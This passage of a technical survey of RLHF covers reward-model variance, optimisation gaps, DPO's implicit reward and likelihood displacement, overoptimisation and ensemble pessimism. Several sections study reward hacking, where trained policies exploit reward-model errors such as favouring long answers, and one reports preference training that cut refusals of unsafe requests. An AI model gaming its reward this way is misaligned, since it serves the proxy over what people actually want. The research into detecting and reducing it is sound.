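Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version of this for ordinary language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance over the training prompts, raised to the power −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in either the learned or the true reward. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the objective's higher derivatives are small as well as its gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training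 starts.

A higher learning rate can make up for scores that are uniformly too small. It helps less when a reward model separates responses well on some prompts and poorly on others, because the same learning rate applies to every prompt.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach worse

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the gradient depends on the distances between them. The next table compares three rewards, each ranging from −1 to 1, in the three-answer example with β = 1.

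| Reward | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Initial rise in true reward per unit of time | J* after full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 1, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.41 | 0.118 | 0.485 |
| Accurate but compressed | 0.9, 1, −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.040 | 0.386 |
| Inaccurate | −1, 1, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.89 | 0.189 | 0.377 |

Optimising the inaccurate reward initially raises true reward almost five times as fast as optimising the compressed one. It is even faster than optimising the true reward itself, because the inaccurate reward gives the lowest score to A, the most common answer, and so moves probability away from A quickly. After full optimisation, it leads to a slightly worse policy than the other two. The inaccurate reward would therefore be a better choice than the compressed one only for a short run.

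Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, and the table shows some of these models.

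| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs (passes over the prompts), training with one of the learned reward models raised the gold score more than training with the gold reward did. After one epoch, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. These correlations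 come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate but have low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the reward model that gave the largest gain in gold score differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score didn't rise to match. Best-of-N avoids the flatness problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

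### How a mediocre answer holds training up

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies a policy with one excellent response (reward 1), one mediocre response (0.8) and many bad ones (−1). Suppose the excellent response starts at 1% probability, the mediocre one at 20%, and a hundred bad ones share the rest. A response's logit grows in proportion to its current probability, so the mediocre response's logit grows about 18 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the excellent response's probability falls at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, the remaining reward gap is only 0.2 and progress is very slow.

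In simulations by Shang and colleagues, lowering the mediocre response's score to −1 made the policy learn the excellent response directly. This change is a large reward error, but it speeds up training. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response starts out rare enough. The proof assumes exact gradients and responses with unrelated features. When the excellent and mediocre responses share features, learning the mediocre one does not necessarily delay learning the excellent one.

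They found a similar effect in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained on prompts with two formatting rules. The reward was either half a point per rule or one point only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one rule much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier rule, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach both. In some cases where one rule was much easier, however, partial credit taught both quickly and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

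### How far trained policies are from the optimum

Measuring optimisation error requires an estimate of the best achievable value, β log Z(x). Z(x) is the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference policy's responses, so one can estimate it by drawing many responses from that policy, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does.

Rafailov and colleagues found early evidence of a gap without making this estimate. In their film-review experiment, they gave PPO the true reward, and it still achieved less reward at a given KL divergence than DPO did. Reward-model error couldn't have caused that shortfall. But DPO may also have fallen short of the optimum, so the comparison gives only a lower bound on PPO's error.

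Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, directly measured the distance from the optimal policy on small models. The tasks were to make a 33-million-parameter story model write toxic text, to make GPT-2 Medium write one-star reviews, and to fill in 15 missing tokens before a given ending. For each task, they could draw exact samples from the optimal policy, which let them bound log Z from above and below. The rewards were log-probabilities and β was effectively 1, so the KL divergence from π̂ to π̃, in nats, equals the shortfall on the objective.

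| Task | KL(π̂‖π̃), PPO | KL(π̂‖π̃), best other method | KL(π̃‖π̂), PPO | KL(π̃‖π̂), best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Filling in text | 19.4 | 13.3 | 14.1 | 4.9 |

On the reviews, another method roughly halved PPO's shortfall, so at least that much was avoidable, although PPO's figure varied a lot between runs, with an uncertainty of 0.31. The reversed divergence, KL(π̃‖π̂), is large when the trained policy rarely gives responses that the optimal policy gives often. On toxic stories, PPO came closest to the optimum by the first measure but not by this one, which suggests it had stopped giving some kinds of response. Filling in text was much harder because a single network had to learn a different optimal policy for every ending.

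Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) compared newer methods with the optimum in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. To estimate the optimal policy's reward, they drew 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference policy and averaged their scores, weighting each response in proportion to exp(r̂/β). Repeating this for values of β from 0.01 to 10 traces the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence. They also proved that the optimal policy's gain in reward over the reference policy is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences between the two policies in both directions. In the three-answer example, the divergences are 0.162 and 0.185, and the gain is their sum, 0.347.

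The researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter summarisation model and a 7-billion-parameter model trained for safety. Best-of-N was close to the limit throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO were well below it at every KL divergence tested, even though the researchers searched widely over training settings and reported the best runs. Getting close to the limit at the largest divergences took almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed model.

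With 10,000 weighted responses, the estimated KL divergence can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. When β is small, a few responses dominate the average. The estimate of log Z is also slightly too low on average, which would make the trained policies look closer to the optimum than they are.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the gap to a structural limitation of the training methods, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. Best-of-N selects a response separately for each prompt, while a trained network must produce good responses to all prompts with one set of parameters. The gap could come from the network's limits as well as from noisy gradients or too few steps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also suggest that training may have used too few responses per prompt. The PPO and GRPO policies were trained and evaluated with the same reward, so their results concern optimisation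 and don't show which policy people would prefer. DPO learned directly from preference labels, so its gap may also reflect differences between those labels and the reward.

### Credit for individual tokens

A reward model scores a whole response, but training changes the probability of each token. The simplest policy-gradient methods multiply the gradient for every token in a response by the same number. If one wrong date lowers the score of a 200-token answer, the update also lowers the probability of the other 199 tokens. Over many responses these side effects average out, but they add noise to each batch. Several methods try to reduce this noise by dividing the score among the tokens.

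Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing the score too finely can make training less stable. People judge claims and sentences but label only whole responses, so the score contains little reliable information about single tokens. Suppose a response scores 1, its 10 sentences contribute equally, and so do its 200 tokens. A method estimates each part's share by replacing that part and measuring how the score changes. The true share is 0.1 for a sentence and 0.005 for a token. If noise in the reward model gives each measured change a standard deviation of 0.05, a sentence's share is twice that standard deviation and a token's share is a tenth of it.

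Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first. It replaces each sentence with alternatives, uses the changes in score to estimate the sentence's influence, and gives every sentence a positive fraction of the total. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, so mistakes at this stage can't change the sentence's total. Chen and colleagues report more stable training on several datasets and preference results competitive with those of other ways of assigning credit.

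The method gives every sentence a share with the same sign as the whole score, so a false sentence in a high-scoring answer still receives positive credit. In practice, the shares scale each token's update. This reduces noise but introduces some bias, because the result is generally no longer the exact gradient of Ĵ.

### When stopping early helps

Early stopping deliberately leaves some optimisation error. It helps when the reward model's worst mistakes are on answers that training reaches late.

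In this example, two prompts each have two possible answers, whose probabilities change as in the earlier timing table. On the first prompt, the better answer starts at a probability of 10%, and the reward model correctly scores it 0.2 higher than the alternative. On the second, a harmful answer starts at 0.1%, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 higher. After 100 units of time, the better answer has reached 95% and the harmful one only 0.17%, but by 253 units the harmful one has reached 50%. Stopping at 100 units therefore gains most of the benefit and avoids nearly all the harm.

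At the optimum, a KL penalty can't make the better answer common while keeping the harmful one rare. With β = 0.091, the optimal policy gives the better answer only half the time but the harmful answer practically every time. As an answer's starting probability falls, the score it needs to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while the training time needed to reach it grows almost in inverse proportion to that probability. Gao and colleagues found that a larger β acted much like early stopping, but they compared training runs that may not have been close to the optimum.

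Shang and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward is wrong only on sufficiently rare responses, training with it gives nearly the same policy as training with the true reward, up to a chosen time. But the guarantee weakens exponentially as that time increases. For example, if features have length at most 1, reward errors are at most 2 and the policies may differ by 0.01 in total probability, the affected responses can make up about 5 in 10 million at time 1 but only 2 in 100 billion at time 2.

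Stopping early helps much less when the reward model is wrong about common answers. If it scores long answers above better short ones, training favours the long ones from the first step, because the policy's ordinary answers already vary in length. A short run may still look acceptable because the policy has hardly changed, but the reward model is still wrong, so the problem returns if someone trains for longer or uses the same reward model for best-of-N.

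If the reward is correct, as in Li and colleagues' analysis, stopping early only loses value. But the score from a learned reward can keep rising after true quality has peaked, so finding the right time to stop requires new human judgements.

Short runs can also mislead developers who are choosing between reward models. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, a developer comparing results after one epoch would have ranked a learned reward model above the gold reward that defined success. In longer runs with learned reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner than in runs with the gold reward, and sometimes fell.

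## Does training directly on preferences, without a reward model, avoid these errors?

DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Its loss uses only the labelled responses, so it avoids the noise from sampled responses and the faulty KL gradients. It still has reward-model error, because the policy itself defines a reward, which DPO fits to the same finite and noisy labels.

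### The reward inside the policy

The earlier derivation of DPO solved the formula for the best policy for the reward and put the result into the logistic loss, where Z(x) cancels. For M comparisons, the DPO loss is

L(π) = −(1/M) Σ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the learned reward replaced by the implicit reward

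r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, because π_ref exp(r̂/β) equals π. This holds even for the untrained reference policy, whose implicit reward is zero for every response. If Ĵ uses the implicit reward, the optimisation error is therefore always zero, and the whole shortfall, β KL(π̂‖π*), comes from the difference between the implicit and true rewards. If a DPO run stops too soon, the result is an inaccurate implicit reward.

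Chance errors in the labels have the same effect on DPO as on a reward model. If B wins only six of ten comparisons with A in the three-answer example, DPO fits a gap of 0.41 instead of 1, as a reward model would. With β = 1, it then produces B 1.2 times as often as A, instead of 2.17 times. Optimising that reward model exactly would give the same ratio.

### What the labels leave undetermined

Suppose annotators compare only A and B, with unlimited labels. DPO learns the correct ratio between the probabilities of A and B, but its loss doesn't depend on the probability the policy gives C. The policy's true value is 0.411 if C stays at its reference probability of 0.1, but −0.727 if C rises to 0.5.

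A reward model fitted to these labels could also give C the wrong reward. But the second stage of RLHF computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so C can become common only if the reward model scores it highly enough to outweigh the penalty. The DPO loss uses the reference policy only on the labelled responses.

*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) treats training on only the labelled responses as a separate source of error. With β = 0, it bounds the reward lost by the two-stage method (fitting a reward model, then optimising the policy) by twice the largest reward error plus twice the largest error from using finitely many prompts. For methods without a reward model, the bound has a third term, twice the largest error from using only the labelled responses. This worst-case bound applies to a simplified direct method, since the DPO loss at β = 0 doesn't depend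 on the policy. A reward model can also score responses to new, unlabelled prompts. In the paper's simulations, using such prompts improved the policy even when the policy and the reward model shared the same features.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It can therefore fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but it can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

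A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of that token's vector and a hidden vector that represents the context. Suppose, for example, that the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1.5, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", where the first number roughly measures negation and the second emphasis. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of their difference, (−0.5, −1), which points away from negation because "Never" is more negative than "No". Moving the hidden vector by t times this difference changes the logit of "No" by −0.5t, "Never" by −1.75t and "Yes" by +0.5t.

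| Movement t | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.0003 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

The loss falls throughout, but the model ends up answering "Yes" most of the time. The implicit reward is then 0.27 for "Yes" and −0.13 for "No", even though none of the labels included "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

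In one experiment, two chat models were trained directly on preferences to refuse unsafe requests, but both ended up refusing fewer of them. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the model had to learn to prefer one refusal to another. The share of requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

Their analysis attributes the problem to pairs whose two responses the model represents too similarly. To measure this, they add up the model's hidden vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Pairs with higher scores caused larger falls in probability, whereas the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict them. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for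 length, prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses.

A drop in the probability of preferred responses is not always a fault. Developers often train the reference policy on those responses first, so any change from that policy tends to make them less likely. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that the drop is usually harmless there.

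### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that removing the reward model, as DPO does, does not remove overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

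The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a small β often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form of their best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve, so the data don't show which of the two applies to direct methods.

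Part of the explanation is that most preference datasets have only one label per pair. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, whatever the value of β, so the loss sets no limit on the gap. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that is lowest at a fixed gap. In these experiments, IPO kept the KL divergence lower and overoptimised less, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

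The usual training statistics were almost no help in detecting overoptimisation. Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate well. Smaller models relied more on response length, but correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation.

Later work has clarified the causes without overturning the finding. The displacement experiments show how probability can move to responses outside the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need preference data that covers more responses than online methods need, because offline methods can't otherwise keep the policy close to the reference. Adding an explicit KL penalty, measured on the policy's own responses, narrows but doesn't close the gap between DPO and online methods.

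### Which method is better with unlimited data?

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with the two-stage method when labels are unlimited and optimisation is exact. The only remaining error is then misspecification, meaning that the reward model may be unable to represent r* or the policy may be unable to represent π*.

Their examples use two good answers with a true reward of 1 and a bad answer with a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time. A restricted policy must give the bad answer a probability equal to the geometric mean of the good answers' probabilities. A restricted reward model must give the bad answer the average of the good answers' rewards. With β = 0.1, the true values J* are:

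| What is restricted | Two-stage method | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Policy only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward model only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When only the policy is restricted, the two-stage method learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy, so it always does at least as well as DPO, which tries to reproduce the preferences. In an example with several good answers and one bad one, the two-stage method gives a good answer almost every time. DPO keeps the good answers equally likely because they beat each other equally often, and the restriction then makes the bad answer just as likely as each of them.

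When only the reward model is restricted, its best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so the second stage has no reward differences to optimise. DPO reaches the optimum because its policy can represent it. Under this kind of restriction, DPO always does at least as well as the two-stage method.

When both the reward and policy classes are restricted, the two methods give the same result if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a similar equivalence in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for any amount of preference data, provided the policy class contains the optimum for the fitted reward. If one class is larger than the other but both are too small, either method can give the better result. A larger reward class doesn't guarantee a better policy, because a reward that fits the preferences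 more closely can still lead to a worse choice from a restricted policy class.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too limited, because a reward model scores a finished response, while a policy must choose each token by anticipating what is likely to follow. When they deliberately weakened either the policy or the reward model in experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), the results matched the predicted order.

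### How many labels each method needs

The need to anticipate later tokens also affects how many labels DPO needs. Suppose β = 1 and two opening tokens are equally good in themselves. After the first, the reference policy earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while after the second it always earns 0. A reward model can give both openings the same score, but the optimal policy must increase the log-probability of the first by log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62 relative to the second. To learn this, DPO has to learn something about how the reference policy continues, as well as what people prefer.

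Shi and colleagues turn this into a proof for a task with two-token responses. The true reward of the opening token depends on only k of d features, but the optimal policy's weights for that token depend on many more, because they also reflect the reference policy's habits. A reward model trained with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights has an error of at most about √(k log d/M). For DPO, the worst-case error is at least of order d/M. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and all constants dropped, these are:

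| Labels M | DPO, d/M | Reward model, √(k log d/M) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.096 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

Both columns show mean squared errors in the reward gap. For 100,000 labels, the root-mean-square errors are 0.32 and 0.17, which differ by a factor of less than two.

The reward model's bound is lower only when M < d²/(k log d), or about 1.1 million labels here. Above that, the bounds don't show which method is better. The proof also requires the labelled pairs to vary in all d feature directions, so M must be at least 10,000. Searching directly for the best k features would give the reward model an error of about k log d/M, which is below d/M for any number of labels, but that search is impractical when d is large.

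Other conditions limit how far the theorem applies to real training. It fixes the weights for the second token at their correct values, and it measures error on the labelled pairs instead of on the trained policy's responses. Most importantly, without the sparsity penalty, ordinary fitting also gives the reward model an error of order d/M. The reward model's advantage therefore comes from both a simple true reward and a fitting method that can exploit its simplicity. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, most clearly when there were few labels.

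Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, make a different comparison, without assuming sparsity. They study linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features, and measure the loss in expected true reward. Apart from a term caused by the KL penalty, the loss with M labels is of order √(d_R/M) for the two-stage method and d_P/(βM) for DPO, where β is the penalty's weight. With 4,096 features for each and β = 0.1, the two-stage method has the smaller term up to about 410,000 labels, after which DPO's is smaller. If the policy needs more features than the reward, DPO needs more labels to reach that point.

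These rates may exaggerate the difference. If the policy class contains the exact optimum for the learned reward and M is large, the earlier shortfall formula, Var_s(e)/(2β), also gives the two-stage method a rate of d_R/(βM).

Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the true reward isn't linear. The two-stage method then has a constant extra error that more labels can't remove. DPO's extra error is proportional to β. A smaller β reduces this error but increases d_P/(βM), so DPO benefits from a smaller β only with enough labels.

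### Online DPO

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy, gets a label for each, and applies the same loss. The labels may come from people, an AI judge or a reward model.

Sampling new pairs from the policy can help even when neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the truth. Shi and colleagues construct an example with true rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The worst answer's probability must again be the geometric mean of the other two, and the best answer can be at most about 55 times as likely as the middle one. Offline DPO gives the best answer a probability of only 59%, because raising it further would make the middle answer even less likely relative to the worst one, which contradicts the labels. Online DPO gives that comparison less weight, because a policy that favours the best answer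 seldom draws the other two together. It therefore reaches the 55-to-1 limit, which raises the best answer's probability to 87% and J* from 15.6 to 20.3.

Drawing both responses from the current policy isn't quite the ideal choice. For a pair with an implicit reward gap g, a small error in the gap affects the gradient of the logistic loss in proportion to σ′(g), the slope of the logistic function. This slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.018 at a gap of 4, so DPO largely ignores errors on pairs with large gaps. *PILAF* (2025) proposes a sampler that compensates by drawing such pairs more often, with probability proportional to

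π(y|x) π(y′|x) / σ′(g).

The odds of drawing a pair with a gap of 4 rather than a pair with no gap are about 14 times what they are under ordinary sampling. The sampler sometimes takes both responses from the current policy. At other times it takes one from a policy moved further from the reference, proportional to π^(1+β) π_ref^(−β), and the other from a policy moved part of the way back toward the reference, proportional to π^(1−β) π_ref^β.

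Shi and colleagues prove that, with this sampler, the DPO gradient points approximately in the direction that increases J*. The approximation is good when the implicit reward is already close to the true one, but it can fail when rewards are large or the fit is poor. In one of their examples with a restricted policy, online DPO with this sampler did no better than offline DPO.

In the *PILAF* experiments, the sampler produced policies with higher reward and lower KL divergence than the alternatives. It also reduced labelling and computing costs by over 40% when the researchers collected new pairs after each pass through the data. The reward model Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B supplied all the labels, so the saving may differ with human annotators, who are less consistent. The benefit over ordinary online sampling should also depend on β. Shi and colleagues found the two samplers so similar at β =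 0.1 that they used the ordinary one.

### Is a separate reward model worth training?

When people label the new pairs, online DPO has an obvious advantage because it gets new information. It is harder to explain why online DPO should help when a reward model supplies the labels, because all of that model's information about preferences comes from the original dataset, which offline DPO could use directly.

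Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original labels, and used the best and worst as a new pair. The online version won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

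They then tried to rule out several explanations:

- **More training data.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.
- **A wider range of responses for the reward model.** When all the labelled responses came from the starting model, online training still improved the offline DPO policy.
- **A better regulariser.** Both methods used the same one, and the gap remained.

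Reward models that scored a whole response at once were more accurate on held-out comparisons than those that summed token log-probabilities, as a policy does. Including the reference policy, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. When the researchers used each type of reward model for best-of-N sampling, the three types ranked in the same order once N was large enough.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A neural network can learn a simple rule for judging from relatively few labels, and policy optimisation then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well for best-of-N as one the same size as the policy. The theorem for sparse rewards gives a precise case in which this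 explanation holds.

The evidence comes mainly from one summarisation task with an AI judge. Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one they failed to disprove. The explanation implies that the advantage should shrink where judging an answer is as hard as producing it. It also assumes that the simple rule is correct. If annotators reward length, a reward model may learn that preference efficiently, and online training would then exploit it.

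The case for DPO depends on the second stage of RLHF also introducing error. In the film-review experiment, DPO beat PPO even though PPO had the true reward, so a better reward model doesn't help if the policy isn't optimised well against it. Online DPO in Swamy and colleagues' experiments avoids much of this difficulty because it uses the reward model only to choose pairs, then trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss.

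## Which methods reduce reward-model error, and how well do they work?

Every method so far optimises a learned reward, whether a separate model supplies it or the policy defines it. The mean error of that reward under a policy is at most C·ε, and developers can limit its effect in several ways. Pessimism lowers the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain, so that training doesn't favour them. Stronger regularisation limits C, and therefore how much the errors can grow. New labels on the policy's current responses reduce the error where it matters most.

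### Pessimism with several reward models

Pessimism requires an estimate of how uncertain each score is, but an ordinary reward model outputs only the score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, obtained an estimate by training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Where the five disagree, at least some must be wrong. The researchers optimised the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

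In the three-answer example, annotators rarely see C, so reward models would disagree most about it. Suppose five reward models give the scores below. The column before the true reward shows a lower confidence bound, which is a score minus a multiple of its uncertainty, here one standard deviation.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ × variance | Mean − standard deviation | True reward |
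|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0 |
| B | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1 |
| C | −0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0.65 | 0.36 | −1 |

Selecting by the mean returns C, the worst response. All the pessimistic rules return B, which raises the true reward by 2.

If C's true reward had been 2, as the mean suggests, the same choice would have reduced the reward by 1. With this much disagreement, selecting by the lower confidence bound picks C only if its mean score exceeds 2.5, so this method rejects many good but unusual responses. If C's true reward could only be −1 or 2, pessimism would give a higher average reward if the probability of −1 were above one third.

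The case for pessimism about uncertain scores is that the mean score from fitted reward models is not the expected true reward given all the evidence, and that optimisation favours responses the models overrate. If the mean were that expectation, choosing the highest mean would be the best policy on average, however uncertain the scores, and pessimism would be a mistake.

Coste and colleagues tested the ensembles on AlpacaFarm instructions with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. For best-of-N, with N up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels reversed. The researchers saw no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised variance, but they did see it when they used the mean score with the noisy labels.

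With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can reveal only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose each model's error on a response is the sum of a part shared by all the models, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an independent part specific to that model, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A single model's error then has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces this to 0.84, and averaging any number can't reduce it below 0.8. The disagreement between models reflects only the model-specific parts, so it doesn't increase when the shared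 error does.

In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the five ensemble members started from the same language model and learned from the same labels, so they could share errors. If annotators favour long answers, all five models learn to favour them, the variance between their scores is low, and a pessimistic rule applies almost no penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. They also found that using the ensemble's minimum score can work worse than using its mean when the ensemble is too small or its members are too similar, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026).

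### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the ensemble rules from a single formula. They replace the reward model's single score with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards of a response. An imagined adversary may then replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

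r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The algebra is the same as for the best policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. Training then uses r̃ in place of r̂. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the formula becomes

r̃ = μ − s²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest reward in the support of p, which for an ensemble is the minimum score.

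For response C in the table, β = 1 gives an r̃ of 0.82 from the exact formula and 0.65 from the normal approximation. With β = 0.1, the exact value is −0.34, but the approximation gives −11.5, far below the lowest of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71% with five models.

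The formula is pessimistic because of its starting assumption. The same paper starts from a different assumption to derive an optimistic version, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. Since J* is linear in the reward, a developer who trusted p and wanted the highest expected J* would use the plain mean. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty weight equal to the β that limits the policy, but the two can differ.

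The paper contains no experiments, and its rule depends on s² reflecting the reward model's real errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tries to ensure this with conformal prediction, which calibrates uncertainty estimates against observed errors. It then uses the uncertainty to reweight each response's contribution to the GRPO update, and reports better calibration and less reward hacking than ordinary GRPO on three preference datasets.

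### Penalising unfamiliar responses in best-of-N

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. The network predicts well on responses like those and badly on unusual ones, so its squared prediction error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, α. Best-of-N then returns the response with the highest value of

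r̂(x,y) − λ α(x,y).

The method is called "caution" because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards reinforcement-learning agents for visiting unfamiliar situations. It takes about as much compute as running the reward model a second time. In a simplified linear setting, its advantage over ordinary best-of-N provably grows at least as fast as √log N.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, and trained the small network only on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table shows accuracy at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N in brackets.

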